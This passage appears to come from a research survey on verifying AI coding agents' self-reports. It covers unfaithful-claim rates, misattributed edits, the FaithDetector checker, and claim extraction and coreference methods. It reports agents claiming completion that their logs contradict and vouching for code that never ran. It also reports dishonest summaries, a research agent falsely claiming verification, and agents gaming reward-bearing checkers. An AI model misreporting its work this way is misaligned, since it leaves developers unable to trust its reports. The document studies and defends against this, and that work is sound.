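All 339 claims were already in dispute, so they can't show how often reports go wrong. To measure that, Yang and colleagues sampled 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had a usable one. They set aside reports that were out of scope or unresolved, which left 435. One author labelled the claims against the records from before the report, and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two independent codings. They called a claim unfaithful if applicable evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

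Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The 37.24% rate is a minimum for the sample, because reports with unresolved claims stay in the denominator and the annotators may have overlooked some claims.

The study does not split these errors by category, so it does not directly measure misattribution in ordinary reports. The published scores of the study's detector imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful. If 8.3% of those were misattributions, as among the disputed claims, there would be about 40, which is 1.7% of all claims, or roughly one for every ten reports. The 8.3% comes from a sample chosen in a different way, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

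Other studies are larger but don't measure misattribution either. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected. Inaccurate self-reporting appears in 22.58% of these episodes, which is not a share of sessions or reports. They classify a few related errors differently, such as counting it as an execution error when an agent runs its verification against the wrong target. The share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of objections fell. But the rise isn't statistically significant within either editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where this error is more common (26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors).

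Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests that agents had written. They scored each one with a formula:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here *s*<sub>s</sub> measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, *s*<sub>f</sub> whether the agent modified the types of file that the description mentions, and *s*<sub>t</sub> whether the wording fits the type of task. They flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) whose descriptions scored below 0.61. In a validation set of 600 that two authors labelled by hand, about a quarter of the flagged descriptions were not clearly misaligned, and the formula missed nearly half of the clearly misaligned ones.

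The 1.7% figure is far below 37% mainly because the two studies count different things. Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that clearly fail to match the code as a whole, while the 37% includes any report with at least one bad claim. Their formula also barely detects misattribution. If an agent edits config/test.yaml but writes that it edited config/prod.yaml, its score would hardly change because the file type is the same. When they classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand, the most common type (45.4%) described changes the agent had not implemented. Some of those may be misattributions, in which the agent made the change in a different file from the one it named.

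*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build, extend or improve other agents, provides the most detailed audit of versions. The audit compared the builders' final reports with the trajectory, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. These records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on tasks that began with an empty workspace, and 3 of 19 on tasks that improved a working agent. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. For a third group of tasks, the audit also covered the delivered agents, and in 13 of 33 runs the delivered agent reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted.

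In four of the six contradicted reports from the first group, the builder vouched for code, or for a path through it, that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that the final entry point of its repair tool produced the required output on both practice cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run. Wang and colleagues trace a run in which GPT-5.5 described improvements it had made to a file in its fourth round of work. The benchmark had kept the third round, where that file was byte-identical to the one the model had started from. The benchmark picks the round by score, so the model may not have realised which version it was describing. A checker would find the improvements in the trajectory, so it could reject the claim only if it knew which round counted.

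Some developers measure the honesty of their models' summaries. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of an Anthropic system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests), gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The figure is second-hand, and it would not count the agent that sincerely mistook the Settings list for the card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a section on models that uncritically report flawed results, and its summary mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Those cases concern calibration, and an agent that is well calibrated about its answers can still name the wrong file.

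*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) translates an agent's plan, report and log into six types of action, then compares the plan and report with the log. This comparison can expose an edit that never happened. But edits to the Settings list and the card would presumably count as the same type of action, so it would not show that a report had credited the wrong one.

### What FaithDetector's score covers

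Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes a complete report and the trajectory up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the records and returns "faithful" or "unfaithful" with its evidence and reasons. The taxonomy guides the comparison, which includes checking for evidence that belongs to something else. The baseline was the same model, given the same material and a single request, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Neither was given the user's later challenge or the agent's later work.

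The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The main measure, macro-F1, computes F1 separately for unfaithful and faithful claims and averages the two.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Precision on unfaithful claims | Recall on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 93.06 | 90.93 | 86.98 |
| Baseline | 80.42 | 78.75 | 59.71 |

The gap in macro-F1 is 12.64 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. The percentages imply that FaithDetector caught about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims with 42 false alarms, while the baseline caught about 289 with 78 false alarms. But Yang and colleagues did not test how much of this large improvement comes from the taxonomy, and they concede that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

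The published results include no separate score for misattribution, and the overall score is little help in estimating one. FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful claims, so if the sample held about 40 misattributions, the detector could have missed all of them and still reached its recall of 87%. Nothing suggests that it did so badly, but the published numbers don't rule it out. The test also left out the claims that the annotators could not resolve, so it can't show whether the detector would have withheld a verdict on them.

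In the reported success, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll" when the component loaded more entries through a button. The baseline accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it. There was only one list, so the difficulty was in judging the claim rather than finding the component it referred to.

FaithDetector also raised a false alarm. An agent reported that npm install, the command that installs a JavaScript project's dependencies, had generated package-lock.json, a file that records their exact versions. The trajectory showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation then succeeded in the same directory. The baseline and the annotators accepted the claim because the command normally writes this file. FaithDetector rejected it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

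If a reward depends on a checker like this, agents can avoid such a rejection by listing the directory after every installation and rereading every file after every edit. These extra steps take time and tool calls, and each one adds another event that phrases such as "the config" or "the last run" could refer to, as the reading of config/prod.yaml did in the session with the two retry tests.

The "deployed and healthy" claim, however, did need one more observation. When npm install succeeds in a directory without the file, there is little doubt about where the file came from. But the healthy result could easily have come from an earlier commit, because the service was already running before the push and would have looked just as healthy without the fix. A sensible rule is to require a further observation when the existing evidence could equally well belong to another artifact or version.

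### Whose mistake is it?

When a claim fails for the linked artifact but fits another one nearby, the agent may have misattributed the work or the checker may have linked the mention to the wrong artifact. The checker can't assume the agent is at fault. In the error model's example, a checker that links 90% of mentions correctly rejects about 5.6 true claims in every 100 because of its own wrong links. The estimate from the sampled reports is about 1.7 misattributions in the same 100 claims. Most of these mismatches would therefore come from the checker's wrong links, and the two causes would be equally common only if it linked about 97% of mentions correctly.

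Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether the evidence belongs to the named source, artifact and revision. That works once the reviewer knows what the agent named. In the disputed cases Yang and colleagues studied, the user's objection and the agent's reply often revealed what the agent had meant. A checker that runs before anyone objects has to work this out from three questions, whose order matters.

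1. Did the agent name the artifact explicitly? A full path, a commit number or a test name that occurs only once fixes the link. The name can come from the report or from a message that the agent wrote while it did the work. The checker should also settle the version, since "that PR" identifies a pull request but not whether the claim is about the merged contents or the branch.
2. If not, what did the user ask for? A report normally answers a request, and the request may identify one artifact even when the report doesn't. The HTML in the first case matched one renderer and no other. It was also a better guide than the agent's own label, ModelSelectCard, which was part of the mistake.
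3. Does any other candidate support the claim? The checker should look only after it has tried the first two questions, because the same discovery means different things depending on their answers.

If the report's wording or the user's request makes clear which artifact a claim refers to, and the claim is false of that artifact but true of another, the mismatch is evidence that the agent credited the work to the wrong artifact. The second artifact shows where the work was done. If neither the wording nor the request identifies the artifact, a second match is a reason to doubt that the checker linked the claim to the right one.

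| Do the wording and the request fix one artifact? | Which artifacts support the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | that one | supported |
| yes | only another one | contradicted, probably a misattribution |
| yes | none | contradicted, with no sign that the work happened elsewhere |
| no | every candidate | supported, whichever the agent meant |
| no | some candidates | undecided |
| no | no candidate | contradicted, whichever the agent meant |

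The last row depends on a complete list of candidates. Lei and Lei's search missed database.py because they had not included its directory, and a checker with the same gap would wrongly report an agent error with full confidence.

The procedure works well on the three cases from SWE-chat. In the first, the HTML identifies which card is meant. That card lacks the change and the Settings list has something like it, so the verdict is "contradicted" with a misattribution. In the second, "already on that PR" fits only one pull request, and the fix is on its branch but not in the merged version. In the third, "deployed and healthy" comes right after a fix is pushed, so the natural reading is that the new commit is live, but the healthy result is for an older commit. The checker gets the second and third cases right only if it treats each version as a separate candidate.

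"That test passes now" is harder to judge, because the request still suggests the server test and the log suggests the client test. A designer could rule that a report is about whatever the user asked for unless the agent writes otherwise, which would make the claim contradicted. A developer who hasn't read the log would understand the sentence that way, and the report is meant to inform that developer. But the rule would also fault a truthful agent for one careless phrase. If the designer wants to know what the agent meant, the verdict should be "undecided".

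A checker that skips the first two questions and accepts a claim if anything in the trajectory supports it will miss most misattributions. It will never reject a true claim because of a bad link, provided that its search reaches the right artifact. But 25 of the 28 misattributed claims are object or state errors, which Yang and colleagues define as real work or real results credited to the wrong place. The supporting artifact therefore nearly always exists, and the search will nearly always find it. In the three examples, the checker finds the edited Settings list, the branch with the fix and the healthy result, and returns "supported" each time. Lei and Lei's looser test did the same on a small scale when it passed two more claims in which the agent had named the wrong file.

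By the rough figures above, for every 100 claims the change removes about 5.6 wrong rejections but lets through about 1.7 misattributions, plus any other false claims that happen to have support somewhere. A developer who tracks only the share of correct verdicts could easily see it rise, and would keep a checker that can hardly ever catch an agent crediting its work to the wrong artifact.

A language model used as a checker can drift towards the same behaviour without being told to. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a research agent that found the correct title of an essay but falsely claimed to have independently verified seven talks and every condition in the question. Many of the model judges in the study marked no error, apparently because the final answer was right. The example comes from web research, but passing tests and a healthy service could sway a judge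 of coding reports in the same way.

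## How is a claim rewritten so that it can be checked on its own?

A checker has to go back to the agent's original words to tell whether the agent misattributed something or the checker linked the reference to the wrong thing. Many fact-checking systems never show those words to the model that gives the verdict. A claim extractor, usually a language model, splits the text into short claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. A second model then judges the rewritten version.

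Tests of these extractors used biographies, news claims and long answers to general questions, so their results apply to agent reports only by analogy.

### From pronouns to self-contained claims

*Decontextualization* (Choi et al., 2021) defined this kind of rewriting, and *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) states the definition more formally. Let *c* be a claim in a response *r* to a prompt *x*, and let *I*(*c* | *x*, *r*) be what the claim means to someone who reads it in that context. A rewritten claim *m* succeeds if it has the same meaning for someone who reads only *m*. Choi's team asked annotators to make minimal edits, but Gunjal and Durrett object that the annotators had no criterion for choosing between possible edits.

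Fact-checking systems adopted reference resolution gradually. FActScore, the measure that Chiang and Lee corrected, leaves it out. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty from which FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game." Someone who receives only that claim cannot tell who "his" refers to. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024; not the 2026 paper of the same name on multi-step reasoning) adds a separate request in which a model revises vague references. Song and colleagues found this slow and expensive, so their system, VeriScore, resolves references while it extracts claims. The model sees up to three sentences before the one it is working on and one sentence after it.

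Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. They were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so their preference is only weak evidence of whether the references were right.

Claims collected from journalists' fact-checks have the same problem. For example, "unemployment is rising" cannot be checked without a place and a date. For *AVERITEC*, a dataset of 4,568 real claims, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) had annotators add the missing context from the fact-checking article. For an agent's report, that context has to come from the trajectory.

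### Claimify's three stages

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that can decline to rewrite a sentence. Given a question and an answer, it processes the answer one sentence at a time in three stages, making a separate request to a language model for each stage.

In the selection step, a model checks whether a sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute, and removes the rest. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and removes the adjective. It ignores unclear references during this step. The model is run three times on each sentence, and the sentence moves to the next step only if verifiable content is found in at least two runs.

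In the disambiguation step, the model checks a sentence for two kinds of ambiguity. Referential ambiguity means it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to, as with every noun phrase in "They will update the policy next year." Structural ambiguity means the grammar allows several readings. If AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have done both things or only one. The model then judges whether a group of readers who saw the question and the preceding sentences would probably agree on one reading. If so, it rewrites the sentence to state that reading. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Again, Claimify keeps a sentence only if it passes in two of three answers.

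Decomposition splits what remains into separate claims and adds the context each one needs, with inferred words in square brackets. For example, an answer to a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East might contain the sentence "John has called for peace", which becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets mark these words as less reliable than the rest, because the original sentence did not include them.

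The model does not treat vagueness as ambiguity, so it leaves a phrase such as "the early days" of a company unchanged. It also leaves an abbreviation unexpanded if the text never explains it, since guessing at its meaning could introduce an error.

Claimify seems to drop few sentences for ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences, and their counts imply that the rule removed only about 1% of sentences beyond those already set aside as unusable. They did not measure how often the model detected ambiguity correctly, which they leave to future work, so the low rate could mean that the answers were clear or that the model missed most of the ambiguity.

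Suppose a developer applied Claimify to the session with the two retry tests, using the user's request as the question and the agent's report as the answer. From those two texts alone, Claimify would resolve "that test" to the server test, as any reader would. It would write that test_retry in the server tests passes now, without marking any uncertainty, and a checker would mark the claim as contradicted or undecided. The other extractors have the same limitation. VeriScore uses up to four neighbouring sentences and SAFE uses the whole answer, but none of these extractors was built to read a log of tool calls.

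If the developer adds the trajectory to the context, readers would probably disagree about what "that test" refers to, so Claimify would drop the whole sentence, including its claim about "the earlier error". If the agent had written "I added the timeout to the config and that test passes now", Claimify would also drop the claim about the config, even though the trajectory settles it. Unlike an undecided claim, a dropped sentence produces no verdict, so a score that averages verdicts would not reflect it.

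### How much detail to add

Gunjal and Durrett argue that a rewritten claim must identify the people, events and circumstances it is about when read alone (decontextuality), while adding as little as possible (minimality). They call a claim that meets both criteria a "molecular fact", in contrast to the "atomic" facts that systems like FActScore extract.

They define minimality by the evidence that a claim leaves available. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of rewrites that all specify the claim fully, and let $\mathcal{E}(m)$ be the set of documents that fully support the rewrite *m*. The best rewrite is

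$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

Their example is a claim about a medal won by Ann Jansson. Several people may have that name, so adding "the Swedish footballer" is useful. Adding her date of birth and club would also identify her, but few documents about the medal would mention her date of birth, and a strict checker would reject the others as evidence.

In the session, "the config" can go wrong in both directions. The agent's own claim is true in every row of the table.

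| Rewritten claim | Amount of detail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added a timeout to the config. | too little | supported or contradicted, depending on which file the checker opens |
| The agent added a timeout to config/test.yaml. | enough | supported by e3 |
| The agent added a timeout to config/test.yaml, which the client tests load. | too much | undecided, because no event records which file the tests load |
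| The agent added a timeout to the production config. | wrong | contradicted, because config/prod.yaml has no timeout in e5 |

The detail about the client tests is probably true, since the client test passed after the edit. But the agent did not claim it, and a checker that requires evidence for every part of a sentence would withhold a point for something the extractor wrote. Adding the word "production" does more harm. An extractor might add it because e5 is the last event before the report, or because people often mean the live settings when they talk about the config. The fuller sentence looks more precise than the agent's, and the judge cannot tell from it that "production" is a guess.

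### An experiment on adding too much

Gunjal and Durrett measured how often a rewrite makes a claim harder to support. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and broke the answers into atomic facts. They rewrote each fact with both SAFE's revision prompt and a simpler prompt that left the model freer to add information. They kept the rewrites that contained at least two of the original facts. For example, "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018", which also asserts that the album is a compilation.

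For each of these rewrites, a language model wrote an article that supported every fact in the answer except one of the added ones. In the example, the article would include the release date but not that the album was a compilation. A separate model then checked the original fact and the rewrite against the article. If it judged the original supported and the rewrite unsupported, the added detail had changed the verdict.

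| | SAFE's prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that contained several facts and passed the filters | 8.49% | 23.39% |
| Verdict flipped from supported to not supported | 3.94% | 13.42% |
| Flipped rewrites that really added too much, by hand review | 43.8% | 72.5% |
| Rewrites that really added too much, as a share of all claims | 1.7% | 9.6% |

Gunjal and Durrett did the hand review themselves and decided that many of the flips came from additions the claim needed. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" is a different claim from "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15", and an article that never mentions the United States shouldn't support the second. The flip here shows that the original claim was too loose.

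The articles were written to omit the added fact, which real evidence might include, so the percentages measure only how many claims are vulnerable. Even so, if claims were independent, a 9.6% rate would mean that about 64% of ten-claim reports contain at least one claim that could lose its verdict because of an unnecessary addition. With SAFE's stricter prompt, the figure would be about 16%.

### Names that several people share

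Adding too little to a claim also causes problems. Gunjal and Durrett took 726 claims from the biographies that Chiang and Lee had collected for names shared by several people, and checked each claim against the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and the supporting page was about the right person. They compared their own method with the two earlier prompts and with the original claims. In their method, a model first decides whether the name is ambiguous and what would distinguish the people who share it, such as a profession, and then adds only that.

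| Version of the claim | Average words | Correct | True, but pages about several people support it | True, but no page supports it | False, but some page supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fact | 7.6 | 68.7% | 16.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 12.0% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Simpler prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 9.2% | 4.8% | 9.8% |

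All three rewrites did better than the original facts, mostly because fewer claims matched several people at once. The drawback, shown in the next column, is that the share of true claims matching nobody rose from 1.8% to as much as 4.8%. Rewriting helped much less with false claims. Molecular facts did best, but the checker still accepted about six in ten false claims, because a page about somebody with that name seemed to support them.

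The simpler prompt has the highest score overall, so the case for molecular facts depends on minimality. In a hand review of 25 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found that 52% of the molecular versions were both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simpler one. SAFE's prompt never added too much, but it left 76% of the claims ambiguous. These are small samples, and a method that gets only about half of its rewrites right does not solve the problem.

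Their method would also need changes before it could work on agent reports. It assumes that only one thing in a claim is ambiguous, but "that test passes with the new config" has two. It also relies on what the model remembers from training to decide whether a name is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson criticise the method because a model that relies on memory instead of the text can introduce errors, and because it forces the model to pick a reading even where none is clearly right. A model also cannot recall how many config files a private repository has, so the checker has to list them.

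### Testing a rewrite by its outcome

Researchers have usually asked people to judge whether a claim contains enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson consider these judgements subjective and a poor guide to whether the claim will work in a fact-checking system. In their example, John Smith argues for government regulation as a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find that he opposes regulating something else, and the checker would reject an accurate claim. A sentence about the halted Florida recount can say "the court" without naming it, even though this seems incomplete, because it can only mean the United States Supreme Court.

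They therefore test a claim *C* by checking whether adding context changes its verdict. A model first writes *C*<sub>max</sub>, a version with all the context that the question and the answer can supply. The system then searches for evidence for each version separately and judges *C* against the first set, *E*<sub>C</sub>, and *C*<sub>max</sub> against the second, *E*<sub>max</sub>. If *E*<sub>C</sub> supports *C*, the system also checks whether *E*<sub>C</sub> supports *C*<sub>max</sub>. The table shows every possible result and how often each occurred for Claimify's claims with Google as the search engine.

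| Does *E*<sub>C</sub> support *C*? | Does *E*<sub>max</sub> support *C*<sub>max</sub>? | Does *E*<sub>C</sub> support *C*<sub>max</sub>? | Good result? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* already has all the context | | | yes | 16.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 47.6% |
| yes | yes | no | no | 7.9% |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 5.8% |
| yes | no | no | no | 6.5% |
| no | yes | not tested | no | 5.0% |
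| no | no | not tested | yes | 10.8% |

The 5.8% row counts as good because the added context made the search worse. *E*<sub>C</sub> supports both versions, but the search for *C*<sub>max</sub> did not find that evidence.

In the 7.9% row, both versions receive the same verdict and the claim still fails. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that says Stephen Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. An extractor might shorten it to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search for the short claim could find John Miller, who designs buildings, and lead to the verdict "supported". The full sentence is also supported, but by evidence about Stephen Miller. The error would be hidden if the system reported only the verdict, but if it cited its evidence, the user would see a building architect offered as support for a claim about immigration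 policy.

The outcome test gives a rough idea of how often a wrong link still leads to the right verdict. Roughly 19% of Claimify's claims had a bad result, and about two in five of those had matching verdicts, so a developer who compared only verdicts would miss them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues guard against the same problem by crediting a verdict only if the system's evidence resembles what the annotators found. That requires labelled evidence for every claim, which the outcome test doesn't need.

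Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method from Wanner and colleagues that splits and rewrites each sentence in a single request. All four ran on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of claims that follow from the text, how accurately each method covered the verifiable details in a sentence and left out the rest, and the share of good results in the outcome test with each of two search engines.

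| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Accuracy on details | Good results, Google | Good results, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 78.6% |

Claimify's clearest advantage is that it captures more of the details. VeriScore's claims follow from the text just as often as Claimify's, but they leave out many details that a checker could have verified. In the outcome test, the gap between Claimify and the others is only one to two points, and with Bing its lead over VeriScore could be due to chance.

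The outcome test also doesn't detect wrong links that the extractor makes. Metropolitansky and Larson ran it only on claims that had already passed the check for following from the text. The model builds *C*<sub>max</sub> by adding to *C*, so a wrong name in *C* would appear in both versions, and the verdicts would agree. Only the check for following from the text can catch a wrong name, but when they reviewed 80 of its decisions by hand, they disagreed with five. In three of those, the model had passed a claim that didn't follow.

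One of the three was a wrongly resolved reference. An answer listed medical breakthroughs, including immunotherapy, brain mapping and digital health. Under digital health, it mentioned tools such as telemedicine and health apps, then said "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable. The extractor took the phrase to cover every breakthrough in the list, so its claim said that immunotherapy, brain mapping and the others could make healthcare more affordable. Agents often write their reports as bulleted lists, where a phrase like "these tests" under the last bullet can cause the same mistake.

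For an agent's report, the outcome test could take little compute, because the checker searches a repository and a log instead of the web. A checker that opens the last file whose name fits would contradict the claim about "the config" and support the one about config/test.yaml. The verdicts differ, so the claim needed the path. "That test passes now" is harder, because writing *C*<sub>max</sub> requires choosing a test. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest repeating the evaluation with different versions of *C*<sub>max</sub>. With two candidate tests, a checker could try both and keep the verdict if it was the same for each. Claimify's rule is stricter and drops the sentence when readers would disagree about its meaning, even if every reading would lead to the same verdict.

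### Training the extractor

Claimify needs several requests for every sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model (8 billion parameters) to do similar work in one request. The model decides whether a sentence has verifiable content, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies relationships such as cause or attribution that the claims have to preserve, and then writes the claims. If the question and the two sentences on either side don't settle a reference, the model is instructed to answer that the sentence cannot be decontextualized.

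The model first learned from 13,700 examples written by a much larger model. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of three equal parts:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{verifier}} + r_{\text{checklist}}$$

The format part rewards output that a program can read. The verifier part is higher when a fact-checking model, given the extracted claims, comes close to the correct label for the original sentence. For the checklist part, another model judges each claim on several criteria, including whether it has the qualifiers it needs, names things explicitly and adds nothing the text doesn't support. These criteria are close to Gunjal and Durrett's two demands.

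The trained model averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75 over six tests. VeriScore's prompt on the same small model scored 69.76, and the new prompt on a model with 405 billion parameters scored 71.07. The gain is modest, and the scores are based on verdicts on whole sentences or answers, so they don't show whether the model resolved references better.

The verifier part of the reward would be risky on its own. It gives the extractor full credit for a correct verdict based on the wrong evidence, so it doesn't train the extractor to find the right Miller. Magomere and colleagues don't study that case, but they did try training with only the format and verifier parts. The model learned to write fewer and coarser claims, and on a dataset unlike its training data its macro-F1 was 64.94, against 68.57 for the same model without training. With the full reward it was 67.23, still slightly below the untrained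 model. For agent reports, a designer would want the checklist to cover whether each claim names the right artifact, which requires labels.

The format part may also discourage the model from declining, because it lowers the reward for an empty list of claims. The model therefore loses some reward when it leaves out an ambiguous sentence, unless it writes its refusal into the list.

### Rewriting the sentence or storing the link separately

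A checker doesn't have to change the agent's sentence at all. Zhuang (2025), in *PASS-FC*, describes a fact-checking system that keeps each claim as it is and attaches two fields, one that describes each person or thing in the claim and one for the period in which the claim has to hold. For the config, a record of this kind could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's words | "I added the timeout to the config" |
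| Mention | "the config" |
| Link | config/test.yaml |
| Version | as of e3 |
| Reason for the link | the only file that the agent edited |
| Other candidates | config/prod.yaml |

The value in a field can change a verdict, just as an edit to the sentence can. Zhuang gives the example of an undated claim that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. The system attached the year 2023, found statistics that listed 93 for that year, and labeled the claim contradicted. Statistics for 2024 would have supported it. When a claim has no time expression, Zhuang's rule is to use the date on which the dataset's annotators checked it. For an agent's report, the obvious default is the time when the agent wrote it. That suits "that test passes now" better than "I added the timeout", which describes an earlier event.

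When Zhuang removed the time field, average accuracy across five datasets fell by about two points. He did not separately test removing the field for people and things, which is where a link would be stored. Neither his study nor Metropolitansky and Larson's compares the same links stored with and without a separate field, so the case for using one is based on reasoning, not a direct test.

An extractor can accidentally correct a false claim. Suppose the agent wrote "I added the timeout to config/prod.yaml" but edited config/test.yaml. An extractor that reads the trajectory to resolve references may well "clarify" the claim by substituting the path the agent actually edited. The judge then finds the edit and returns "supported", so the agent's error goes undetected. To prevent this, an extractor should add a name only where the agent gave none. If the record keeps the agent's words next to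 the link, a simple program can enforce this rule by checking whether the sentence already contains a different path.

A separate field also makes errors easier to trace. A developer can compare the stored link with a labelled one to see whether the checker chose the wrong file or misjudged the right one. With a rewritten sentence, the developer must work out which words the extractor added. Changing the words can also affect the judge, as Wührl and colleagues found with official medical names.

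However, many fact-checking models expect a plain sentence and some evidence, so a program has to turn the record back into a sentence before the judge can check it. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise. In "I added the timeout to the config [config/test.yaml]", they give the judge the path and show which words the extractor added.

The record helps most with "that test", which could mean the client test or the server test. Claimify has to either name one test in the rewritten sentence or drop the sentence. A record can leave the link empty and list both tests as candidates, so the checker can judge the claim against each one. The client test passed and the server test failed when the agent last ran it, so the checker can return "undecided" with both results attached.

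## How well do language models resolve references, and do they notice ambiguous ones?

A checker can leave "that test" unresolved only if it detects that the phrase has two possible referents. In most designs, a language model would have to detect this. Researchers have often measured how well language models resolve references, but seldom how well they detect ambiguous ones. These studies have mostly used news, fiction and short invented sentences.

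### How coreference systems work

Older coreference systems use one component to find the mentions in a text and a second to compare them and group those that refer to the same thing. Later systems do both at once. For each stretch of text up to a maximum length, they predict which earlier expression it refers back to, called its antecedent, or that it has none. They may score two antecedents as almost equally likely, but their output normally contains only the highest-scoring one.

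*Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to have a language model resolve references. In the first, the model reads a passage and answers a question such as "What does 'it' refer to?" In the second, the prompt marks every mention in a document and leaves a blank after each one, and the model fills the blanks with numbers, using the same number for mentions of the same thing. The second method usually scores higher, but the model has to reproduce the whole document and often adds words, so a program can't match its answers to the original text. An earlier study had excluded such outputs from its results. When Gan and colleagues included them, the score fell from about 89 to 59.

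They fix this by asking the model for one cluster number at a time, which stops it from inventing text. This suits a checker, which has only a few mentions to resolve in a report and doesn't need a model to copy out thousands of lines of log.

### The shared tasks of 2025 and 2026

The usual measure of coreference systems is the CoNLL F1 score, which averages three F1 scores. MUC looks at the links between mentions, B³ at how much of each mention's cluster is right, and CEAF-e at how well whole clusters match the true ones. For the best system of 2026, the rounded scores give

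$$\text{CoNLL F}_1 = \frac{83 + 75 + 73}{3} = 77$$

That system competed in the multilingual shared task that Novák, Konopík and their colleagues organise. Since 2025 the task has had one track for language models and another for all other systems. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák et al., 2025) reports the first results in this format.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
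|---|---|---|
| Data | 22 datasets, 17 languages | 27 datasets, 19 languages |
| Systems | 4 language models, 5 others | 4 language models, 6 others |
| Best specialised system | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best language model | almost 13 points lower | 74.32 |

The data changed between the two years, so the gap within each year is more informative than the change in any one score. Language models trailed specialised systems by almost 13 points in the first year and by less than 3 in the second. The same team won the specialised track both times with CorPipe, a system trained only for coreference. The team's 2026 entry combines seven models with about 42 billion parameters in total.

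The best language models were Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters in 2025 and Gemma 3 with 27 billion in 2026, both open models that competitors had fine-tuned on the task's data. Models that worked from a prompt and a few examples did worse. In 2025 these were Gemini 2.5 Pro and a combination of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, and both entries still beat the organisers' baseline. In 2026 the only prompted model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 46.19, compared with 54.54 for a baseline whose design had not changed in four years.

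Part of that gap probably comes from each dataset's conventions, such as which phrases count as mentions. A trained model can learn these, but a prompted model has to guess them from three examples. A checker doesn't need to follow annotation guidelines, so a prompted model's low score may understate how well it would resolve "the config". Haiku is also small, and no one entered a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which Yang and colleagues used for FaithDetector. Newer models may do considerably better.

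Novák and colleagues ordered the 2026 test documents by the distance between the first and last mentions of their entities and tracked how scores changed as that distance grew. CorPipe and the best language model held up well over long distances, while the other systems got noticeably worse. The two leading language-model entries both used mainly Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and their overall scores were within half a point of each other. But on the documents with the longest distances, one held steady and ranked first among all systems, while the other dropped by about 15 points. On the French literary texts, the first scored 80.2 and the second 60.5.

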